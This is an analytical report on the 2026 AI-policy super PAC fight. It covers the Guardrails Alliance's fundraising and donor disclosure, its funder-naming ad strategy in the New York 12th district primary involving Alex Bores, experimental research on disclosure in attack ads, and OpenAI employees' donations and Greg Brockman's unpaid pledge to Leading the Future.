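Going by the June evidence, the Guardrails Alliance is best described as a super PAC funded by a few progressive organizations and some AI researchers, one of whom gave a large sum. "Backed by tech workers" is fair, since people at OpenAI gave their own money to oppose a network that their company's president helps to fund. But that doesn't mean tech workers supply most of the money. The $215,000 from the four named employees is less than 2 percent of the total that the group had reached by October.

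### Did it reach $15 million?

The $11.7 million that Curi reported on 14 October was 78 percent of the Guardrails Alliance's fundraising goal, with less than three weeks left before the election.

The total the group had raised grew from $5 million on 18 June to $11.7 million on 14 October, an average of about $57,000 a day. At that rate it would have had about $12.8 million by election day, 3 November. It may have raised more, because gifts to political groups tend to speed up as a vote approaches. To reach $15 million by then, it would have needed to raise money almost three times as fast.

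This calculation makes two assumptions that favor the group. The first is that the June and October figures count the same things. If the $5 million included pledges that donors paid over the summer, the October total includes that same money. The second is that the $15 million goal covered both organizations. News reports in June treated it as the super PAC's goal. If they were right, any part of the $11.7 million held by the nonprofit should be excluded, which would put the super PAC below 78 percent of its goal.

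Outsiders can't fully check the October total, because a 501(c)(4) doesn't report its fundraising to the FEC. The known ad spending, $300,000 for Bores and the $1.2 million announced in October, comes to $1.5 million, only 13 percent of what the two organizations had raised. The super PAC may have kept the rest for the last weeks of the campaign, when it added targets, or the money may have gone to organizing and lobbying through Guardrails Action.

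The super PAC's part should be easier to establish. Its post-election report, due on 3 December, covers money received and spent up to 23 November, and together with the earlier reports it gives the super PAC's receipts for almost the whole election cycle. Subtracting the super PAC's receipts up to 14 October from the $11.7 million total gives only a rough idea of what Guardrails Action had raised by then, because the total could double-count any money that one organization gave the other.

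### What Guardrails Action can keep private

Guardrails Action will have to file a public tax return each year. The return shows total income, total spending, senior staff pay and the larger grants to other organizations, but not the names of donors. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year has until May 2027 to file for 2026 and can ask for six more months, so voters in November 2026 had no official figure even for how much money the organization had.

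The public could learn about its money sooner if it spent some on elections, either by giving to the super PAC or by buying its own ads. If it buys ads, it may also have to name donors who gave in order to influence elections. Money it spends on lobbying, research, events or letters to candidates does not appear in FEC records.

Whether this makes Guardrails Action a "dark money" group depends on the definition. Citation Needed applies the label to Build American AI, which is on Leading the Future's side, and to Public First Action, noting that neither has to disclose its donors. By that standard, Guardrails Action is one too. Campaign Legal Center defines dark money groups more narrowly, as those "which spend money on elections without disclosing the sources". That definition would include a nonprofit that pays for a super PAC's ads but not one that only lobbies, even if it keeps its donors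 secret.

The narrower definition is more useful here because it focuses on whether money from Guardrails Action reached the super PAC. Transformer criticized Public First Action for this kind of transfer. If the super PAC's reports list Guardrails Action as a large donor, the same criticism fully applies to Guardrails. If they don't, Guardrails has a better record than Public First on this point, and its super PAC is about as open as Leading the Future's.

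Guardrails Alliance has sometimes been careless about the difference between dark money and disclosed donations, if a web page in its name is really its work. The page, *Who's behind it*, presents three of Leading the Future's backers as suspects in a police file and labels Marc Andreessen a "dark money donor". Directly above the label, it lists his contributions to Leading the Future, which are not dark money because that super PAC publicly reported them to the FEC. The page has a notice that Guardrails Alliance paid for it. But it sits on a general hosting service and calls Greg Brockman a former president of OpenAI, though he still held that post in October, so it is weak evidence of what the organizers would say.

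Guardrails mainly objects to the influence of AI investors rather than to secrecy, and that objection would stand even if all donations were public. A teachers' union that gives to a super PAC doesn't have the same kind of stake in the outcome as an investor in dozens of AI companies. So keeping donors private at Guardrails Action would not refute the group's case against Leading the Future.

But they weaken its standing to make that case. Guardrails asks voters to judge a candidate by who paid for the ads, yet it withholds that information for part of its own operation. Its organizers could fix this without a change in the law by publishing the names of Guardrails Action's large donors and the share of the $11.7 million that each organization raised. Some donors might object, particularly AI company employees who fear for their jobs. That is a decent reason to protect an engineer who gave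 $500, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of someone who gave $500,000.

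## Advertising that names the funders, and the New York primary

The Guardrails Alliance can't afford to run as many ads as the industry, so it tells voters who paid for the industry's ads. Adam Green told Wimbish that the group cared less about matching the industry's volume of ads than about turning that volume "from an asset to a liability". If voters dislike a donor enough, each new ad the donor buys gives them another reason to vote the other way. Green compared the plan to the torpedo that blows up the Death Star.

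The plan has four steps:

1. Leading the Future buys ads for or against a candidate, usually on subjects other than AI.
2. Guardrails runs its own ads telling voters who paid for the industry's ads and what those donors want.
3. Voters turn against the candidate the industry favors.
4. Other candidates notice and refuse the industry's help.

A small budget could be enough for this, because Guardrails only has to add one fact to ads that voters have already seen, not introduce a candidate or explain a policy. But the plan fails if any step fails. Although the industry will certainly buy ads, the plan would succeed only about one time in five if each of the other steps had a 60 percent chance of working.

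Green cited the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race as a precedent. He said Elon Musk spent $30 million on it and that the money "motivated people to march to the polls and vote against him". Musk's candidate lost by about ten points. But Wisconsin voters already knew Musk, who was then working for the Trump administration, campaigned in the state in person and handed out million-dollar checks. Far fewer voters have heard of Marc Andreessen or Greg Brockman, so Guardrails has to explain who these donors are before it can turn voters against them.

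Green also said a richer group couldn't warn voters that ads about their health care really come from "Big AI", because Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands".

### What voters already thought

Many people were already suspicious of AI before Guardrails ran its ads. The Pew Research poll that Wimbish cites found far more pessimists than optimists about AI's effect on society, though 44 percent of respondents were neither. Nearly 60 percent did not trust companies to develop AI safely. That figure is the most useful one for Guardrails because its ads attack the companies' motives, not the technology.

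Distrust decides votes only if voters care about the subject. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters." Kovacevich speaks for the industry, but polling supports his point. When the firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen more than any other issue.

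Guardrails has a partial answer to this. In its ads, it complains that rich people are buying a seat in Congress, which can anger voters who don't care much about AI. The Pew questions don't measure that anger.

### Experiments on naming donors

Several political scientists have tested how voters react when they learn who paid for an ad, mostly using the same experimental design. They invent an election, show people an attack ad, randomly vary what each person learns about the sponsor, and then ask what they think of the candidates. Because chance decides who learns what, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the information about the sponsor.

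In a large, geographically representative sample of American adults, Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov found that attack ads from unknown independent groups worked better, on net, than ads from candidates (Washington Monthly, *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective*, 2012). Voters tend to punish candidates for going negative. *Attacks without Consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments with an ad that was identical except for its sponsor. Candidates benefited when a party attacked for them, and benefited more when an outside group did. A super PAC with a bland name, such as Think Big, is well placed to gain from this.

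Naming the donors seems to reduce this advantage. In an earlier experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, participants supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who had funded the group behind the ad. In 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler told some participants about the donors through news reports and others through the ad itself. Once people knew the donors, the group's attack was only as effective as a candidate's.

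The 2015 experiment also compared groups funded by small and large donors, and disclosure gave the small-donor groups no advantage. That casts some doubt on the Guardrails Alliance's hope that voters will trust teachers and engineers more than investors.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested the wording at the end of the ad. They paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read about a fictional state senate race between the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and James Cook, rated both candidates on a five-point scale, and then watched a professionally made ad attacking Erickson.

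The researchers assigned each participant to one of seven versions of the ad and reported the results for five:

- an ad with no statement of who paid for it;
- an ad from Cook's own campaign;
- an ad from a fictional group called USA Forward;
- the same ad with a note that USA Forward does not disclose its donors;
- the same ad with a list of USA Forward's top donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each.

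All five versions of the ad hurt Erickson, whose rating fell by more than one point in every group. Only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. The donor list softened the attack a little, leaving him with about as many votes as the ad from Cook's campaign did and significantly more than the ad that admitted to hiding its donors. But the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of the ad with no statement or the ad that gave only the group's name.

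The size of the sample partly explains these weak results. With 2,020 people and seven versions, about 290 people saw each one. When about 16 percent of people support a candidate, the gap between two groups of that size has to reach roughly 6 percentage points to be statistically significant:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 290) ≈ 0.06

A smaller effect could be real without showing up, and many elections turn on less than 6 points.

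The experiment does support Guardrails' choice to name the funders. Telling people that a group hid its donors had almost no effect, whereas naming the donors may have had some. So an ad about "dark money" would probably achieve less than one about particular billionaires.

Guardrails is attempting something harder than these researchers tested. The researchers named the donors in the attack ad itself, whereas Guardrails has to buy separate ads and hope that the same people see them. They also asked for opinions minutes after the ad, while voters may not cast their ballots until days later. And their participants had no earlier opinion of the candidates or donors, because both were fictional. This last difference could help Guardrails, since a real donor with a bad reputation ought to put voters off more than an invented one.

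The experiments also tested only attack ads, where naming the donors protects the candidate under attack. They did not test whether naming donors turns voters against a candidate the donors praise. Yet Leading the Future spends mostly on supporting candidates. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of FEC filings, counted $26.3 million in spending by the network up to 22 June. About $8 million of that went on attacking one candidate, Alex Bores, and most of the rest supported other candidates.

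### Why the industry targeted Alex Bores

Bores, who was 35, had represented Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked from 2014 to 2019 at the data company Palantir, where he eventually led its work with the federal government. He says he quit because Palantir was helping the first Trump administration deport immigrants.

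In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat.

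The industry opposed Bores over the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which he wrote. A single new member of the House could do little to the industry, so the attack makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores described it that way during the campaign. Shaunna Thomas told Wimbish that the donors were treating Bores as a defector and "trying to teach someone in a similar position not to do it". Kovacevich, who is much closer to the industry, also thinks Leading the Future is warning politicians that they will become targets if they push for AI rules without consulting the industry.

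The network's early ads were openly about AI regulation. One argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes how the network also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of the network's backers. Voters who disliked Palantir would surely have wanted to know that, so this was close to an ideal case for the Guardrails method of naming the funders.

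Voters can know who paid for an ad and still wonder whether it is true. Transformer noted that Bores's account of leaving Palantir was "beginning to show some cracks". Bloomberg had reported that he cited burnout and travel when he left, and Politico had reported that he still owned Palantir stock in January 2026. The stock brought him at most $2,500, which went to immigrant rights groups, and he may have had several reasons for leaving. Still, an ad about AI billionaires did not resolve whether his account was accurate.

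### The money on each side

Leading the Future began spending first, through its Democratic arm, Think Big. It had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when the Public First network put in its first $450,000 through Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The later figures in this table come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

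| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| 1 June | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 17 June | $7.8 million | $6.9 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |

When Guardrails launched, news reports put the spending against Bores at $7.6 million. Think Big had almost finished spending by then, while Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending faster than ever and overtook it within a day or so.

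Bores had other wealthy supporters. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic, committed $3.5 million and set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, began with a large gift from one Anthropic employee.

Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores, and evidence linking them to Larsen's super PAC, according to *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026), a copy of an article in The Verge. The super PAC declined to comment. If the link is real, Bores's side was doing something similar to what Guardrails accused the industry of, because viewers didn't know who was behind the videos.

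Rogelberg puts the total at $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Sledge counts $21.3 million because he includes only the two large networks. The difference of nearly $6 million came from other groups that supported Bores. Larsen's commitment and the Guardrails ads make up about $3.8 million of it, and Dream NYC probably accounts for much of the rest.

The Guardrails Alliance's first purchase was tiny by comparison:

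$250,000 ÷ $21,300,000 ≈ 1.2 percent

For every dollar Guardrails spent on those ads, Leading the Future spent about $32 attacking Bores and the Public First network spent more than $50 supporting him. By the end of the race, Guardrails' spending had reached nearly $300,000, still only 1.4 percent of what the two networks spent combined.

### The ads and the result

Guardrails released its two videos on 18 June, after early voting had begun. One said "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat with millions of dollars, and added, "Let's send them a message."

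The reference to Trump was probably the strongest part of the ad. Hardly anyone in a Manhattan Democratic primary wants to be on the same side as a major Trump donor, and viewers can react to that without having an opinion about AI. In a Republican primary, though, the same fact about the donor could easily help the candidate, which limits where the method can work.

The claim that the industry was trying to buy the seat was also incomplete by then, because AI donors were spending heavily on both sides. By primary day, Bores's supporters had spent more than twice as much as his attackers.

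Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9 percent |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9 percent |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9 percent |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2 percent |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1 percent |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0 percent |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes, so Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of the people who voted, had chosen him instead. To change the result by itself, Guardrails would have had to win over one Lasher voter for every $116 of its first $250,000.

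This price isn't absurd in a race where outside groups on the two sides of the AI fight spent about $250 per vote cast. But a shift of 2 percentage points is only a third of the smallest difference the 2016 experiment could reliably detect. The research therefore can't rule out that ads naming the funders could swing a race this close, but it provides no good evidence that they would.

### Why one race can't settle it

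The biggest problem is that the Guardrails plan depends on voters punishing the candidate the industry favors, and the industry had no candidate in this race. Leading the Future attacked Bores but did not spend money to elect Lasher or anyone else. A voter furious about AI money could vote for Bores in protest, but could also vote for Lasher without helping a candidate the industry had paid to elect.

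Voters who wanted stricter AI laws could also choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to AInauten News' *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of an article in The Verge. The candidates differed so little on policy that the race depended largely on personality and local loyalties. Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him, 40 times what Guardrails spent on its first ads.

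Lasher and Schlossberg also used Guardrails' method of naming funders against Bores, telling voters that Larsen's money would make him a puppet of the crypto industry. So voters heard from both sides that rich technology investors were trying to buy the seat. This may have turned some voters against Bores and led others to decide that the two sides were equally bad.

Even the warnings about Leading the Future mostly came from outside Guardrails. Bores had been talking about the network's attacks for months, and reporters across the country had covered them. Most voters who cared who was funding the attacks had probably found out before 18 June. The published polls stop in mid-May, so they can't show any change after Guardrails began its ads.

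The polls do help test a different claim, that the industry's attacks made Bores more popular. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), a Verge article, describes him as a candidate "whose popularity surged" after a pro-AI super PAC targeted him. Polls by the firm GQR did show Bores rising from 11 percent around the start of March to 26 percent in mid-May, but they also showed Lasher rising from 11 to 23 percent, and nobody in the AI industry was attacking Lasher. Polls by another firm, Hart Research, showed Bores rising from 19 to 21 percent between March and May and Lasher from 14 to 20. Each poll had only 400 or 500 respondents, so these changes are uncertain, but they look more like two serious candidates becoming better known than a backlash that helped only one.

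Guardrails could test its method properly in an ordinary election by choosing at random which neighborhoods get its ads and then surveying voters in all of them. The ads would then be the only systematic difference between the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point shift toward a candidate with about 35 percent support, the survey would need roughly 9,000 responses from each group, and more if people in the same neighborhood tend to vote alike. A small super PAC would struggle to pay for that in one district, but it could combine the results from several races.

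Leading the Future's choice of races makes the method even harder to test. Transformer pointed out in March that the network had backed several candidates who were going to win anyway. The network spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans with Trump's endorsement who both won outright. Even if ads naming their funders had reduced their vote share by a few points, both would almost certainly still have won.

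### How each side read the result

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and promised to protect children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg notes that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Leading the Future got little for its $8 million if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, but it did better if it wanted to frighten other politicians. The politician who wrote the country's best-known AI law had run for higher office and lost, and a state legislator considering a similar bill may remember that defeat rather than Lasher's views. The attack ads may have had little to do with the result, since Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favorite, but the defeat can still deter legislators who blame the ads for it.

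Public First had shown that it would spend heavily to defend a politician who takes on the industry, but it did not get the victory it wanted. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group had hoped to take credit for electing "a vocal AI regulation champion".

The Verge's headline called the race a draw, which seems about right for the two networks. Those who see it as a setback for the industry can point out that Bores finished far ahead of Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and that the attacks had made Bores nationally known. Sledge went further in late October, suggesting that this one primary may have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". AI super PACs spent little on contested races in the autumn, which fits that view, but public anger over data centers and jobs was growing at the same time and could explain the retreat just as well.

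On any of these readings, the Guardrails Alliance had little influence on the result, which is reasonable because it entered the race five days before the vote with about 1 percent of the money. The defeat is therefore only weak evidence against its method, and a victory would also have revealed little about it.

### Whether candidates will refuse the money

The last step of the plan matters most, because Guardrails can't afford to fight every race. It needs politicians to conclude that the industry's help loses them more votes than it wins. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* directs readers to a "No Big AI Money Pledge" that campaigners have already drawn up.

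A candidate can return a check from an AI executive but can't stop a super PAC from running ads, only disown them in public and ask the group to stop. A pledge could still be useful, because Guardrails could easily attack a candidate who signed it and then said nothing about $500,000 in supportive ads.

The best precedent for advertising that names the funders involves AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Wimbish compares Guardrails with American Priorities, a pro-Palestinian super PAC formed to counter AIPAC's spending. On the night Bores lost, Darializa Avila Chevalier won the primary in the neighboring 13th district against Representative Adriano Espaillat, after attacking him for taking money from AIPAC and its donors. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) described AIPAC's role in elections as "in some ways, a litmus test" for Democrats in competitive primaries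 for safe seats.

So a funder can become a burden to the candidates it supports, at least in one party. But many Democratic voters already felt strongly about the war in Gaza, and the candidates in the 13th district disagreed about Israel. AI has not yet divided Democrats in the same way. Bores and Lasher, for example, held similar views on it.

Sledge reports that AIPAC "moved its spending underground", and AI donors could respond the same way by giving through groups voters have never heard of. The experiments suggest that attack ads from such groups would work well. Guardrails can name only the donors it can identify, and a "pop-up" super PAC can keep its donors hidden until after the vote.

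## Pressure on AI companies from their own employees

Few voters had strong feelings about Greg Brockman, but OpenAI's employees knew him as one of their company's leaders. His donation to the Leading the Future network gave them something to argue about with their managers. The network then lost a promised $25 million, more than twice what the Guardrails Alliance and its nonprofit had raised by October. Guardrails claimed part of the credit, though the timing is mostly evidence against that claim.

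### From protests at work to election money

The Next Web connected the launch of Guardrails with two causes that tech workers had organized around that year. One was their employers' contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Early in 2026, federal officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis during a crackdown on immigrants. *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* reports that workers across the industry, including several at OpenAI, signed a letter to their chief executives. The subject was awkward for Brockman because he and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

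The other cause was the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which had clashed with senior officials over limits on the military use of its models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers then complicated its attempts to reach a deal.

Workers also worried about their jobs. By the time Guardrails launched, technology companies had laid off about 150,000 people in 2026. At Meta, more than 1,600 employees petitioned against software that tracked them at work and collected data for training AI models that could replace them.

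Petitions like this one have a mixed record. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for political action by workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles returned, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 separate actions. Anonymous leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions and forum discussions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, followed by lawsuits at 16 percent.

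Employees won their best-known victories early, when Google gave up Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, and successes have since become rarer. Abdalla attributes the rarer successes partly to companies, which now retaliate against activists more often and sign contracts that bar them from canceling in response to worker pressure. It is uncertain whether the number of actions actually fell, because newspapers may have covered fewer of them.

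Even when employees win, the result binds only their own company. After Google left Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. A law would apply to every company, which is probably the best reason for a worker who wants to change the industry to put money into elections. Abdalla's list of actions for tech workers ranges from quitting to sabotage and includes lobbying, but not campaign donations.

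The people known to have given to Guardrails do research at OpenAI, and the best AI researchers have more power over their employers than almost anyone else in the industry. Curi notes that competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation if they wanted to keep such people. A popular explanation, that tech workers turned to elections because they had lost their influence at work, therefore doesn't fit these donors, though it may be true of the Meta petitioners.

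### Who gave, and why

WIRED first reported on the OpenAI donors on 15 July 2026. Two days later, Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, counted seven donors among the company's current employees, including the four whose names were public (Cerón Uribe, Wu, Steele and Wolfe). Fearn also reported that the super PAC had received $741,778 by 30 June. The $205,000 from Cerón Uribe and Wu was 28 percent of that total.

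All four named donors work on the risks of AI. Steele and Wolfe work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Cerón Uribe, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2022, has worked on limiting the harm the company's products might do to society. In a statement to WIRED, Cerón Uribe worried that this research "will have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Cerón Uribe also named Brockman as one of the billionaires trying to keep AI unregulated and called the decision to donate "easy".

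The only donor whose reasons are on record gave because of AI safety and Brockman, reasons that have little to do with ICE, layoffs or workplace tracking. Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix may still have hoped to unite all these grievances in one movement.

David Farhi, a research manager who left OpenAI in 2025 after seven years, also donated to Guardrails. The group expected to list John O'Farrell, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, as a donor too. He wrote in The New York Times that his former colleagues were using Leading the Future to "intimidate politicians".

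OpenAI employees also gave to political causes other than Guardrails. Cerón Uribe supported Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million on Alex Bores's behalf, and gave $28,000 to three candidates: Bores, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave those three campaigns about $220,000 in total, slightly more than the $215,000 in known gifts to Guardrails. The campaign money probably came from more people, because federal law caps gifts to candidates.

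Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, describe Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep", while OpenAI's biggest employee donors backed the candidate Brockman's money was being used to defeat. A gift to a group that favors regulation is therefore better evidence of the donor's own views at OpenAI, where it took some courage, than at Anthropic, where it meant agreeing with the boss.

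### OpenAI's position on political giving

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes two statements from May 2026 in which OpenAI spokespeople denied a connection to Leading the Future. Employees were not satisfied, and at a meeting that month they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the network. On 28 May the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, criticized part of an AI bill in Illinois. Gizmodo reports that Brockman's donations were drawing renewed attention around that time.

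On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The company published the post the same day.

OpenAI's post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) allows employees to donate to and advise candidates, campaigns and political organizations in a personal capacity, but says that "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI". The company itself had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and it had no PAC funded by employees. It promised to be open about any change. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and denied directing the network or having "visibility into their operations".

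The claim about money appears to be true. A Leading the Future spokesperson also told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that the network had never received funding from OpenAI.

OpenAI's post leaves Lehane's role in Leading the Future out of its account of the company's independence. Lehane had told WIRED that he helped set up the group and generally consulted with Brockman on political giving, though he was not involved in the group's daily work. OpenAI's spokesperson described a smaller role, telling Transformer that he "was consulted" when the group was starting and had no current role. The Tech Oversight Project accused the company of "outright lies". That accusation is too strong, since the post's claims about money hold up, but employees had good reason to want to know about Lehane's involvement.

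The policy also protected employees who opposed Brockman, because OpenAI would have struggled to justify objecting to $5,000 from a researcher after calling $25 million from its president a private matter. When WIRED asked about the gifts to Guardrails, OpenAI pointed to the same blog post.

But the two gifts differ because many people took Brockman's for company policy, and few would take a researcher's that way. Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that political gifts by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company" and that boards should consider the effect on its reputation.

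Donating also carries some risk for employees, because managers can look up all but the smallest gifts in a committee's public filings. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits, but does not connect them with political donations.

### Brockman's second $25 million

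News reports describe Brockman's change of plan in ways that are easy to misread. Curi wrote on 7 October that he had "pulled" a $25 million donation out of Leading the Future, which sounds like a refund. In fact the Brockmans had promised the network $50 million in two halves. They paid the first and never paid the second, so there was nothing to return. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, sets this out from the New York Times report of 30 September, and the federal filings agree, listing $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. (Their actual political gifts also come to $50 million, because of the $25 million for MAGA Inc., which adds to the confusion.)

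| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Brockmans give Leading the Future $25 million |
| February 2026 | Leading the Future tells the Times that another $25 million will come in the first quarter |
| 31 March | The quarter ends without the gift |
| May | OpenAI employees question Lehane about the network |
| 1 June | OpenAI publishes its position on political giving |
| About 11 June | Brockman tells staff that he has no plans to give more |
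| 18 June | The Guardrails Alliance launches |
| 15 July | WIRED reports that OpenAI employees have given to Guardrails |
| 30 September | The Times reveals Brockman's message and the unpaid pledge |

Brockman announced the decision only to his colleagues, in a message on the company's Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He said he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

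His stated reason was the trouble the network was causing at OpenAI. He did not tell staff that he had changed his mind about AI regulation. He had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions, which may also have been a reason. The pledge was already more than two months late when he wrote, so his enthusiasm may have faded before the employees' meeting with Lehane.

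Still, the message is good evidence that employees mattered. Brockman had some reason to flatter the people he was writing to, but he had no need to mention the donation unless many of them were upset about it. Lovely's headline credits the employees alone with forcing him to back down.

The case that Guardrails influenced OpenAI's reversal is much weaker. The group said that pressure from inside and outside the company had led to it, but Brockman announced the decision in a message to staff about a week before the group's launch and a month before the public learned that his employees were funding it, so neither event can explain it. Guardrails had registered in May, and its organizers may have been talking to OpenAI employees by then, though none of the published accounts describes such contact.

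It could have helped afterwards, because Brockman's phrase "at this time" left him free to change his mind, and from July he would have had to do so while his own researchers were publicly funding the other side. By the autumn, however, many others were also attacking the network. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse its money. The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, were running their own campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, which had a coalition of more than 50 groups and a pledge for politicians to sign.

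Even a small share of the credit for the decision not to pay would matter to a group of this size. A 5 percent share would be equivalent to taking $1.25 million from its opponent, about what Guardrails spent on its October advertising campaign. The true share can't be measured and could be zero.

The episode also suggests that protest at work still had some effect. OpenAI employees complained to their managers in May, and by mid-June the company's president had stopped donating. Some of the employees also spent money supporting Bores in June, but he did not win the seat. Abdalla's study covers Google and Microsoft, which can replace most protesters, so its pessimistic findings may not apply to a laboratory that can't easily replace its researchers.

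Brockman's first $25 million stayed with Leading the Future, which in October was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report. Brockman had recently signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails accused some industry leaders of publicly supporting safety rules because voters like them, while funding candidates who oppose those rules. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donations.

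### Whether a few donors speak for the workforce

The seven donors make up well under 1 percent of OpenAI's staff, and one of them gave nearly all the known money. They are also an unusual group, because people who choose to study the dangers of AI were probably already worried about them, while engineers who build products or sell them to businesses may see things differently. The donations therefore don't show that OpenAI employees in general oppose Leading the Future.

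Thomas responds that Guardrails doesn't depend on them. She told WIRED that the group was unusual in representing a broad set of interests. That is a fair description, since the coalition includes teachers' unions. It answers the suspicion that a few rich researchers control the group, but it isn't evidence of what the rest of OpenAI's employees think.

Petitions are a better guide to employees' views than donations, since signing one is free and open to engineers on temporary visas, who can't legally donate. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more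 than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

Concern about safety is clearly common in these companies and extends well beyond seven people, but it doesn't necessarily translate into support for Guardrails. An employee could sign a petition about the pace of AI development and still dislike a super PAC run by progressive Democrats, or prefer the Public First network, which also funds Republicans. An anonymous staff survey could show how many employees agree with the donors.

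Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, gave a different reason to take the donors seriously, telling Fearn that the people building the technology have "the greatest visibility into current risks and capabilities". On this view their small number matters less, because they are more like expert witnesses than elected representatives. Their expertise is a good reason to listen to Wu or Cerón Uribe on whether AI systems are safe, but it gives no special weight to their opinions on which candidate should represent Manhattan, and a donation to a super PAC mostly expresses that kind of opinion.

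## The general election campaign and its results

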